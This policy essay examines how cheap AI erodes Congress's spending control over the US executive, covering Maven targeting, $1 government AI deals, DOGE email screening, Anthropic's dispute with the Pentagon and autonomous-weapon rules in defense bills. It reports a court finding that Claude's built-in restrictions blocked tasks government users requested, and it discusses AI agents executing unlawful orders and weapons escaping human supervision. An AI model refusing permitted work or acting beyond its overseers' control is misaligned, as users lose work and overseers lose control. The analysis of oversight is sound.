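The budget committee's veto would probably be unlawful in the United States because of *Chadha*. Congress could instead appropriate money for only the first batch of a weapon and require a new law for the next.

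Other parts of the German system do not depend on the legislature keeping the government in office. Congress could require presidents to state the force's capabilities, maximum size and cost when they request authorization, and could make every authorization expire after a year. The expiry rule would matter most for long wars, such as those presidents have fought under the 2001 authorization.

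## Government AI that needs few new staff and little new money

Germany's budget committee reviews defense contracts worth more than €25 million, and committees of Congress expect the Pentagon to ask before it moves large sums within its budget. Both rules apply only to large sums, so if AI lets 20 people do what once took 2,000, some important activities could become too cheap to trigger such rules. AI may also replace officials in carrying out a president's orders, and the threat of losing a job or going to prison does not deter software.

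### The Maven figures

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows possible targets and available weapons on one map. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises. Soldiers practiced finding targets, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that American forces used in the Iraq War, which had more than 2,000 staff.

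Rozenshtein called this a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which is too strong. The corps fired at practice targets, with no enemy shooting back. Probasco relied partly on unattributed interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, many of whom had worked on the system. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and the 20 people do not include those companies' employees. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the software correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts.

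Newer evidence comes from combat. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. An unnamed official credits language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. These figures are good evidence that the software speeds up targeting, but they do not show that the military fought with fewer people. The military used the gain to hit more targets. Each strike uses up a weapon, so faster targeting probably made the war more expensive and brought the Pentagon back to Congress sooner with its $80 billion request.

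Surveillance uses up nothing comparable. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites collect in a single day. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts. Congress never had to refuse such a program because it would have been too expensive to propose. Software can now do the initial review, leaving analysts to check what it flags.

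### Leading models for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, announced that any participating agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA 2025). Agencies had previously paid $191 per user per year, a spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. For an agency licensing 100,000 employees, the annual price fell from about $19 million to $1. Anthropic offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency, and xAI offered Grok for $0.42, according to GSA.

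The agency says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings are probably overstated if the agency assumed every employee would have been a customer at the old price, since many agencies would have bought nothing. But ChatGPT subscriptions for all 3.5 million at $191 each would have cost about $670 million a year, which agencies would have had to find in their budgets. The companies' low prices let officials introduce AI across the government without asking Congress to pay for it.

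OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to charge more. OpenAI's new agreement, which GSA expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, gives agencies a 50 percent discount on usage for 27 months. Anthropic followed with a 40 percent discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has twice extended its $0.47 offer, which now runs until February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

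Under the new agreements, an agency that uses AI more pays more. Wilkinson cites analysts who warn that such bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Unpredictable bills make budgeting harder but could help Congress, because an agency that overspends may have to ask for more money, as the Pentagon did over Cambodia. However, neither agreement requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can start a small project with money it already has.

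### The price of screening ten million records

Suppose a Defense Department office wants to screen ten million one-page records for people who might deserve investigation. The example assumes the following round figures:

- An analyst costs the government $150,000 a year, works 1,800 hours and needs two minutes per record.
- A model costs $5 per million tokens it processes and $25 per million tokens it writes. A token is a piece of text slightly shorter than an average word, and leading developers have charged prices in this range.
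- The model processes 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each record.
- If analysts check the records that the model flags, they spend ten minutes on each.

| Method | Work for people | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts read every record | 185 analysts for a year | About $28 million |
| A model screens every record, and nobody checks | None | About $75,000 |
| A model screens every record, and analysts check the 1 percent it flags | 9 analysts for a year | About $1.5 million |
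| A model screens every record, and analysts check the 15 percent it flags | 139 analysts for a year | About $21 million |

The House Appropriations Committee (2025), in its report on the 2026 spending bill, set a $15 million threshold for reprogramming, or moving money within the defense budget. For weapons purchases and research, the threshold is $15 million or 20 percent of the budget line, whichever is less, according to the negotiators' statement on the final law, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. Transfers count cumulatively, so the Pentagon cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large transfer into small ones.

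An office that moved $28 million to pay for analysts would need the committees' consent. Moving $75,000 to pay for the model would not require consent unless the money came from a research line smaller than $375,000. The model's exact price hardly matters, since it would have to be 200 times higher for the total cost to reach $15 million. Even if the model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning about each record, the cost would be about $2.6 million.

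The threshold applies only to moving money, so an office that already has enough in the right account could hire the analysts without asking for approval. But few offices have $28 million to spare, while almost any office has $75,000.

Most of the remaining cost comes from human checks. Screening becomes expensive again if the model flags more than about 11 percent of the records and analysts check every flagged record. An agency could save money by skipping the checks, but this would harm innocent people whom the model flags by mistake. A law requiring a person to review every flagged record would protect those people and make large searches expensive enough for Congress to notice.

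### Screening federal employees' emails

Officials considered this kind of cheap screening in 2025. In February the government's personnel office emailed federal employees to ask for a list of about five things they had done the previous week. Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting staff, said he would treat silence as a resignation. According to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, three sources expected officials to use a language model to judge from the replies whether each job was essential. At the example's prices, processing two million replies of 150 words each would cost less than $5,000.

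It is unclear whether DOGE used AI to screen the replies. Baio reported in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses* that Musk denied a language model would assess them. In a later letter published by Rep. Beyer's office, members of Congress said only that DOGE had "reportedly" analyzed the emails with AI. Rozenshtein presented the screening as fact in his lecture, but later told the law professor Jack Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far it had gone.

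A second report, Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (April 2025), covered a Reuters story that AI was already monitoring messages at the Environmental Protection Agency. The story relied on two unnamed people, so the evidence is thin. A lawyer at a firm that the magazine consulted said the government may always have had the power to read its employees' email, but she did not think agencies were doing so. With millions of employees, reading everything would have taken an enormous staff.

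Officials also resisted. FBI Director Kash Patel, a Trump ally, told his staff to pause replies to the February email. The Defense Department, the State Department and the National Security Agency told their employees not to respond, and the personnel office then told agencies that replies were voluntary. The agencies' refusal limited what Musk's team could collect by asking employees, but it would have done less to stop software with direct access to the mail servers.

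### Fewer people to refuse or leak

O'Keefe and colleagues explain that human staff restrain a president partly because the law protects employees who refuse to break it, and a later administration can prosecute those who do break it. Staff also have political and moral views. Employees who spoke up exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. By default, AI agents would have none of these reasons to refuse or speak up. The agents could also finish an unlawful action before a judge could stop it, and victims of an online attack might be unable to tell that the government was responsible.

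Earlier cases support part of this argument. Hal Knight told a senator about the falsified records of the Cambodia bombing, and in 2026 the Treasury's general counsel resigned rather than carry out the $1.776 billion plan. But most people in the Iran-Contra operation kept quiet, so no particular official can be relied on to speak up.

The number of officials still matters, even if few of them would ever leak. If each person who knows of an unlawful program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 86 percent with 2,000 people and about 2 percent with 20. These percentages are correct only if the chances are independent, and in practice colleagues influence one another. Even so, a program with a hundredth of the staff is plainly easier to hide.

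Funding limits also depend on people, because the Antideficiency Act's criminal penalties can deter officials but not software. If software approves payments, only the people who set it up have reason to fear prosecution. Engineers could design AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, and companies can set contract terms on how the government uses their models, but Congress has not required either.

AI could also make the remaining staff more obedient. In his conversation with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein imagined a system trained on a president's speeches and corrections that officials would have to consult before making decisions. Nobody would lose a job, so the change would barely show in the budget. Goldsmith asked whether such a system could have judged the second strike on an alleged drug boat on September 2, 2025, which Trump later said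 he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein replied that Trump's preferences are unstable, and that the system would matter most for minor decisions that nobody close to the president monitors.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies a similar argument to whole populations. It argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI did that work and taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, even if nobody seized power and elections continued. The Bourbon kings, who had enough income to rule without calling the Estates General, are a fair precedent.

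Dependence on citizens has not always led to representation, though. The Soviet Union needed millions of workers and soldiers but never gave them free elections. The United States still depends heavily on taxes from wages, so the paper describes a long-term danger. Officials could lose their influence much sooner, because agencies can replace them one office at a time.

### Harsh laws and limited enforcement

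In his lecture, Rozenshtein points out that lawmakers have relied on limited enforcement when writing laws, setting harsh penalties because they expected agencies and prosecutors to pursue serious cases and mostly ignore trivial ones. The Supreme Court has generally declined to review decisions not to enforce a law, because agencies have to choose how to use scarce resources.

If a violation carries a $10,000 fine and the agency catches one violation in 100, the average fine per violation is $100. If software detects every violation and sends out the notices, the average rises to $10,000, although Congress has neither changed the law nor paid for more investigators. To bring the average back down, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

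Rozenshtein acknowledges that consistent enforcement could be fairer because it would leave officials less room for prejudice. He also expects presidents to argue that their duty to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed requires it. But a president who can detect every violation could still ignore those of his supporters and pursue his critics for offenses they did commit. Such selective enforcement would be hard to challenge in court.

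Some penalties still need people and buildings. Rozenshtein imagines software that finds every visitor who has overstayed a visa and opens a case against each one. Arresting, holding and deporting those people would take officers, cells and aircraft, which cost far more than the software. Complete enforcement is cheap mainly where an agency can impose a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a benefit, by letter.

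### Slow agencies and elected presidents

Even supporters of the hypothesis expect the government to adopt AI slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues call its adoption of software clumsy and think it will lag behind private companies for some time. Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build a presidential control system within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that a complete version was unlikely, but thought it would be easy to have a model score every asylum application and to adjust it to favor refusals or approvals. According to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, DOGE tied AI so closely to job cuts that employees saw it as a threat and may have delayed its use.

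Access to AI has still spread quickly. Nextgov/FCW, a news site on government technology, reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had almost 1.7 million users. Palantir says the number of Maven users doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS estimates that it has reached roughly 80,000. These figures do not measure how much work the software does, but slow adoption is much less reassuring than it was in 2025.

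Goldsmith also asks why presidential control of the bureaucracy would be bad, since voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Presidents have long tried to impose their will on agencies, and voters can more fairly hold a president responsible for an agency's decisions if the president controls the agency. Rozenshtein suggests that people imagine the same power in the hands of a president they oppose. He concedes that the disagreement comes down to whether the president alone represents the voters, or whether democracy also depends on Congress and a partly independent civil service.

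Goldsmith's argument is strong for choices that the law leaves to the president, such as how strictly to review permits. In those cases, an official who quietly obstructs a policy is overruling the voters. The argument does not justify obeying an order that breaks a funding limit. Voters elected Congress too, and an official who refuses such an order is following a law that Congress passed.

### What control of spending still reaches

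The most expensive military AI is easy to find in the budget. The administration requested about $1.07 trillion in the main defense spending bill for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended almost the same total but added about $92 billion in areas it considered critical, including munitions, drones and defenses against drones. The request included $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related system for coordinating strikes, according to CSIS.

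Maven has depended on Congress from the start. Its team received money from Congress within two months, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. It had cost about $70 million when an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judged that it would not save enough in salaries to cover its cost. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formal program with its own place in the budget. Lawmakers can therefore cut it or attach conditions to it by name, which they could not easily do with Total Information Awareness before they learned about it from the press.

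Chips and data centers also cost billions, but they give Congress less control than drones do. Private companies build data centers for all their customers, so an agency that rents a model pays only for what it uses. Congress sees the larger costs when the government buys its own computers or needs a model on classified networks, where installation takes a lot of work, according to a Pentagon official.

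| Capability | Main expense | Does control of spending reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleets of armed drones | Aircraft and munitions, which the military must replace | Yes, through yearly purchases |
| Large custom systems such as Maven | Contracts over many years | Yes, once the system has its own budget line |
| Mass arrests from AI-generated lists | Officers, detention and transport | Yes for the arrests, hardly for the lists |
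| AI-run hacking or influence campaigns | Few staff and modest computing | Only if the agency runs out of money it already has |
| Searches of records or employees' messages | Perhaps thousands of dollars, without human checks | Only through an explicit ban |
| Automated fines and benefit denials | Little once the software works | Only through an explicit ban |

Lawmakers can therefore still use their control of spending to limit AI that destroys things or moves people, but that control is weak for AI that sorts information. Several of the low-cost uses mainly affect people inside the United States, including the government's own employees. Lawmakers could forbid any of these uses through a funding limit, but they would not learn from a budget request that an agency was violating it.

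The new usage-based agreements could give some warning, because each agency will receive a bill for the AI it uses. Congress could require agencies to report these bills by office. A sudden rise in an office with no approved AI program would be a reason to ask questions, although the $75,000 search might be too small to stand out even there.

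## The Anthropic dispute and the AI rules in the defense bills

When Congress has not limited how an agency may use an AI model, the only limits may be those in the supplier's contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies to drop such limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused, and the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems. The dispute drew attention to how little Congress had legislated about military AI. By July, both chambers' drafts of the 2027 defense policy bill contained rules on autonomous weapons.

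### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth directed his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the next steps as an appeals court recorded them:

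- On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the term.
- On February 26 Anthropic refused.
- On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk".
- On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest.

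This kind of designation lets a department keep a supplier's products out of its own and its contractors' computer systems. Congress created the power in a 2018 law on procurement security, and it has also banned suppliers by name. The defense policy act for 2019 effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, including Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act banned some foreign AI products such as DeepSeek, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). In Anthropic's case, Congress had left the choice of supplier to the executive branch, and the Pentagon used the power against an American company in a dispute over a contract term.

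In a public statement on February 26, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He also warned that AI could combine records the government can legally buy, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, but thought these two uses went beyond what the technology could safely do or a democracy should allow.

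Pentagon officials said they wanted to do neither, but they objected to a supplier deciding which lawful orders the military could carry out with its software. This worry had some basis in the court record. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported from the opinion that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. The military also used language models to speed up targeting in the Iran war, so a refusal could now interrupt a strike as well as an office task.

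### Opposite rulings in two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on more than one law. On March 26 a federal judge in northern California issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures challenged there while the case continued. In August the court ruled for the company. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

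Anthropic lost the other case, which concerned the exclusion under the 2018 law. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2 to 1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority rejected Anthropic's arguments that the exclusion was arbitrary, beyond what the law allows and unconstitutional.

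The two courts differed most clearly about the Pentagon's motive. The California judge saw the Pentagon's actions as punishment. The appeals court majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company had campaigned for more AI regulation. Both descriptions could be partly true, since the refusal and the company's public arguments concerned much the same subject.

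In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company's main argument is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words point to different threats. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though. The exclusion remains in effect in the meantime.

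The exclusion applies to the military and its contractors, so civilian agencies can still buy Claude at a discount.

### How far a contract can limit the government

The majority wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. It did not have to ask what balance Congress had chosen, because the Pentagon and one of its suppliers were arguing over how the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous attack, and no statute settled that question.

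As a check on the executive, Anthropic's terms had one advantage over most of the laws in the earlier cases, because they did not depend on a troop deployment, a budget request or a report to a committee. A model's refusal to search Americans' records works even when the search would cost only $75,000 and no member of Congress knows about it. Such a refusal also partly answers the concern of O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents, unlike officials, will by default carry out unlawful orders.

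The disadvantages are larger. A contract binds only the company that signed it, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. If it runs a model that its developer has released for anyone to use, there may be no supplier in a position to object. A company can also change its mind, as Anthropic did when it loosened its terms. Voters may never see the contract, and so may not know which uses it forbids.

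Company limits also face a democratic objection, which resembles Goldsmith's defense of presidential control over officials. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a supplier with firm views about war could as easily block a use that Congress supports. That is a good reason for Congress to set the limits, but a weaker reason for having no limits, which is close to what "any lawful use" would mean wherever the law sets none.

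The term's effect also depends heavily on what counts as law. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is its own policy, which the defense secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. A contract that permits every lawful use would then permit whatever the new version allowed.

### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

The directive requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though many people read it that way. Kelley Sayler, a Congressional Research Service analyst cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that the phrase does not require manual control, but a person must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why the military will use the weapon. For example, someone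 could study an area, judge that only enemy vehicles are there and launch a weapon that finds and attacks them by itself.

Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it in operations. Both approvals require the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy. The first also requires the under secretary for research and engineering, and the second requires the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements because of an "urgent military need".

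Congress has responded with three reporting rules:

| Defense policy act | What the Pentagon must tell the defense committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days, in a briefing |
| 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including those with a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with its rationale, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver should last | Within 30 days, in writing |

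The third rule is better than it may look because the notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Members can therefore discuss the main facts with colleagues and lawyers, which the Gang of Eight cannot do when it is notified of a covert action.

But all three rules provide for notice to Congress without giving it the power to refuse. Suppose the deputy secretary waives the review of a new drone on March 1 for a campaign he expects to last 90 days, and a unit launches the first drones the next day. The committees may not learn of the waiver until March 31, when a third of the campaign is over. The Pentagon has only 48 hours to report a sensitive cyber operation. It is hard to see why it should get fifteen times as long to report that it has waived the review of a weapon that can kill people.

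The notice also covers only the waiver's expected length. If the Pentagon extends the waiver in the example for another two years, section 1061 does not require it to tell the committees. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the annual reports may not show the extension either, because they would not necessarily include waivers from earlier years. They propose an update whenever a waiver outlasts its announced period and regular updates on waivers with no end date, which would take the Pentagon almost no work.

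### Assessments and a committee on advanced AI

The 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up adoption. Section 1533, the main attempt at supervision, orders the Pentagon to form a team that will write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for choosing future models.

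Congress set no minimum standard that a model must reach. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly understandable, since a number written into law can become outdated and is then hard to change. They are more critical of the act for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined. The timetable is also slow. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, about two years after the act became law. Developers release new leading models many times a year, so some systems in use when Congress passed the act may be replaced before the Pentagon assesses them.

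The act counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and it excludes systems used only for research or testing. The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid assessing every small tool, and GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System are far above it. But AI can reduce the number of people a task needs. A system used only by 24 targeting cells, each with 20 people like the one in the Maven exercises, would have 480 users, and the Pentagon would not have to assess it. The act could instead count a system as major if it helps select people or places for attack, regardless of how many people use it.

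Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. By January 31, 2027, they must send Congress a forecast of how AI will develop, an analysis of how adversaries may use it, and a policy for adopting and controlling it, with safeguards to keep people making the appropriate decisions.

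This is an ambitious assignment for a committee with no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only quarterly, so it might hold three or four meetings before its report is due. Busy members may also send deputies who lack the authority to settle disagreements. In March, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, to cover competition with China among other topics. Even one senator's interest can help keep such a committee active, but Banks's letter is not evidence that this one was.

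| Duty under the 2026 act | Deadline | How outsiders could tell whether the Pentagon met it |
|---|---|---|
| Form the committee on advanced AI | April 1, 2026 | The act requires no report; nothing public showed by June 30 whether it existed |
| Form a task force on safe environments for trying out AI | April 1, 2026 | A briefing to the defense committees by August 1 |
| Form the assessment team | June 1, 2026 | A briefing to the defense committees within 30 days |
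| Report progress on security rules for AI suppliers | June 16, 2026 | The update itself, which goes to the defense committees |
| Report on advanced AI | January 31, 2027 | The report itself, which goes to Congress |
| Finish the assessment method | June 1, 2027 | A briefing to the defense committees |
| Assess the major systems | January 1, 2028 | A briefing to the defense committees |

For most of the 2026 deadlines, then, members of the congressional committees should know the answer, but the public may not. Information about the committee on advanced AI is harder to get, because even those members have to ask for it. The report due in January will be the first firm test, and it will go to a Congress under new leadership.

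### The Pentagon's argument for speed

Hegseth set out the opposite priority in an AI strategy memorandum on January 9. "Speed wins", he wrote, and he judged that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what the people responsible for them intend.

There is a serious case for this view. An enemy that fields better AI first may win battles before a careful review is finished, and soldiers may die for lack of a tool still awaiting approval. Jamming is one reason to make drones autonomous, since one that needs a constant radio link is useless when the link is cut. Units also learn what a system can do mostly by using it. The 18th Airborne Corps improved Maven over a series of exercises, which a long review before first use would have prevented.

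The argument is strongest for software that helps staff plan, translate or sort images, where someone can correct a mistake, and much weaker for weapons that attack without further approval, where a fast mistake cannot be undone. Section 1513 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers and, in doing so, to weigh the benefit of reducing risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. That requirement has little effect if the secretary has already decided in the memorandum which matters more.

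On June 5 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which adds deadlines to the preference for speed. It gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their buying procedures for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several suppliers. Using several suppliers makes sense after the dispute with Anthropic, because no single company could then hold up an operation. But the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish its method for assessing models, so it could start buying them quickly eight months before that method is ready.

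NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, and it orders a review every year after that. The stated aims are to keep up with AI's changing abilities and to ensure adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command". A yearly review is reasonable in itself, because a 2023 policy may not suit the weapons of 2027. Under the 2024 act, the defense committees must receive a briefing within 30 days of any change, but they have no vote on it. The president ordered the update while both chambers were still deciding whether to put the directive into law.

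### The Senate bill, clause by clause

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense policy bill, S. 4784, on June 10. The AI rules in it largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the rules. The committee also supported military use of AI, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and proposing a new command for them.

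The first group of clauses concerns human judgment. The bill repeats the directive's "appropriate levels" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, won the inclusion of the second phrase (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Neither phrase sets a minimum time for a decision or a minimum number of people to make one. On the first day of the Iran war, the military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the work around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and one officer less than a minute and a half. Planners had probably chosen many of those targets well before the war, which would have allowed more time for judgment.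 Still, a responsible human would be involved at either staffing level, even though a single officer would have little time for judgment.

The bill is more useful where it describes what a weapon must be able to do. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene and end its attack. It must have a fail-safe that enables manual control and give the people controlling it adequate monitoring data. Engineers can build these features and testers can check them, which is much harder with a standard like "appropriate".

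The clause is difficult to apply to a jammed drone, because an operator who has lost contact cannot intervene. The Pentagon could comply by programming the drone to return or destroy itself when the link fails, but this would defeat the main military reason for making it autonomous. Or officials could argue that limits set before launch, such as a small area and ten minutes of flight, are a method of ending the attack. That reading would be fairly reasonable for a short flight over a battlefield, but a poor one for an aircraft that searches a whole region for a day. The committee text may leave the choice between these approaches to the department's lawyers.

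Another clause requires records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. This is probably the most valuable rule for Congress, since investigators of Iran-Contra had to rely partly on backup copies of deleted messages. A weapon's records could show its sensor readings, its software version and the confidence level the software assigned to its identification of the target. The logic is harder to record because of the problem Deeks calls the inner box. The rule would work best if the Pentagon recorded enough to rerun each decision.

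Systems must also comply with international law, treaties, the rules of engagement and the department's own policy. This adds little, because the military already has to follow the law of war and the department can change its policy.

### Testing with a third of the budget

The bill would put the directive's existing review into law and set criteria for testing and evaluation. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to ensure that the weapons work "as anticipated" in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Yet the administration's budget request for the year would cut that office by two-thirds.

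If a weapon passes a number of independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. After 300 clean trials, that limit is about 1 percent. If the office could afford 300 trials before the cut, a third of the money would pay for 100 at the same cost per trial, and the limit would rise to about 3 percent. If the military then used the weapon 10,000 times, a 1 percent failure rate would mean about 100 failures and a 3 percent rate about 300.

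Real testing is harder than this. The office learns little from its trials about conditions it did not test, and an enemy will look for those conditions. A software update can also change a weapon's behavior enough that earlier results no longer apply. Simulation can fill some of these gaps cheaply, but only as far as the simulated enemy resembles the real one. The Senate's testing rule is good, but it would accomplish little if Congress also accepted the cut.

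It is also unclear whether waivers would survive, because the Senate text does not directly address the directive's waiver process, as Basumallik and colleagues note. On one reading they would not, because a department cannot waive a statute unless the statute allows it. The Pentagon could answer that Congress meant to write the existing process, which includes a waiver for urgent needs, into law. A middle reading would let the deputy secretary waive the two rounds of approval but not the requirements for supervision, fail-safes and records. That seems the most sensible result, and negotiators could add it to the bill in one sentence. If they do not, the department's lawyers will be the first to choose a reading, as the president's lawyers have been with "hostilities".

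### Incidents, nuclear weapons and people in the United States

Under the Senate text, the Pentagon would keep a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Aviation shows why near misses matter, since close calls are much more common than crashes and reveal the same faults earlier. The repository's value to Congress depends on who can read it and whether units report honestly. An officer may not want to record that a drone nearly attacked the wrong convoy if the entry could end a career or a program. A rule protecting people who report would help.

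The nuclear clause is the firmest in the bill, with no phrase such as "appropriate levels" left open to interpretation. It categorically prohibits using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties, including Democratic Senator Ed Markey and Republican Representative Ken Buck, sought a similar ban in 2023.

It still allows AI to help choose nuclear targets, though, which Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning in a separate bill on June 2. It also seems to allow AI to interpret warning data. A president with a few minutes to respond to a reported attack would still make the decision, but might base it on an AI system's warning that missiles were coming and a target list that another system had drawn up. A ban on using AI in targeting would close part of this gap. Banning AI from early warning would be harder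 to justify, because better software might also recognize a false alarm.

The bill's limits on tracking people in the United States correspond to the second of Anthropic's two prohibitions, and they are weaker than its other limits. The Arms Control Association describes the text as less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. This matters because spending controls work worst on surveillance. A rule should at least settle whether the military may use AI to search data it has bought rather than collected, and whether it may do so for another agency. A defense bill is also the wrong place for a complete answer, because although the National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, the FBI and the immigration agencies do not, and they could buy the same models.

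### The House text and the senators' own bills

The House draft would instead make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, within a year of the bill becoming law. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027, more than a year after the one in NSPM-11. The new policy would have to preserve existing human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

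| Proposal | Main content | Compared with the Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| House defense bill | Orders the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy and to identify who is responsible | Leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon |
| Reed and Coons | Human judgment, testing and review of autonomous weapons | The basis for most of it |
| Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam | "Ultimate human responsibility", among other rules | The committee adopted substantial parts |
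| Gillibrand | Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Goes further on nuclear weapons and is more specific on domestic surveillance |
| Schiff; Slotkin | Separate limits on autonomous weapons and military AI | More specific on domestic surveillance |

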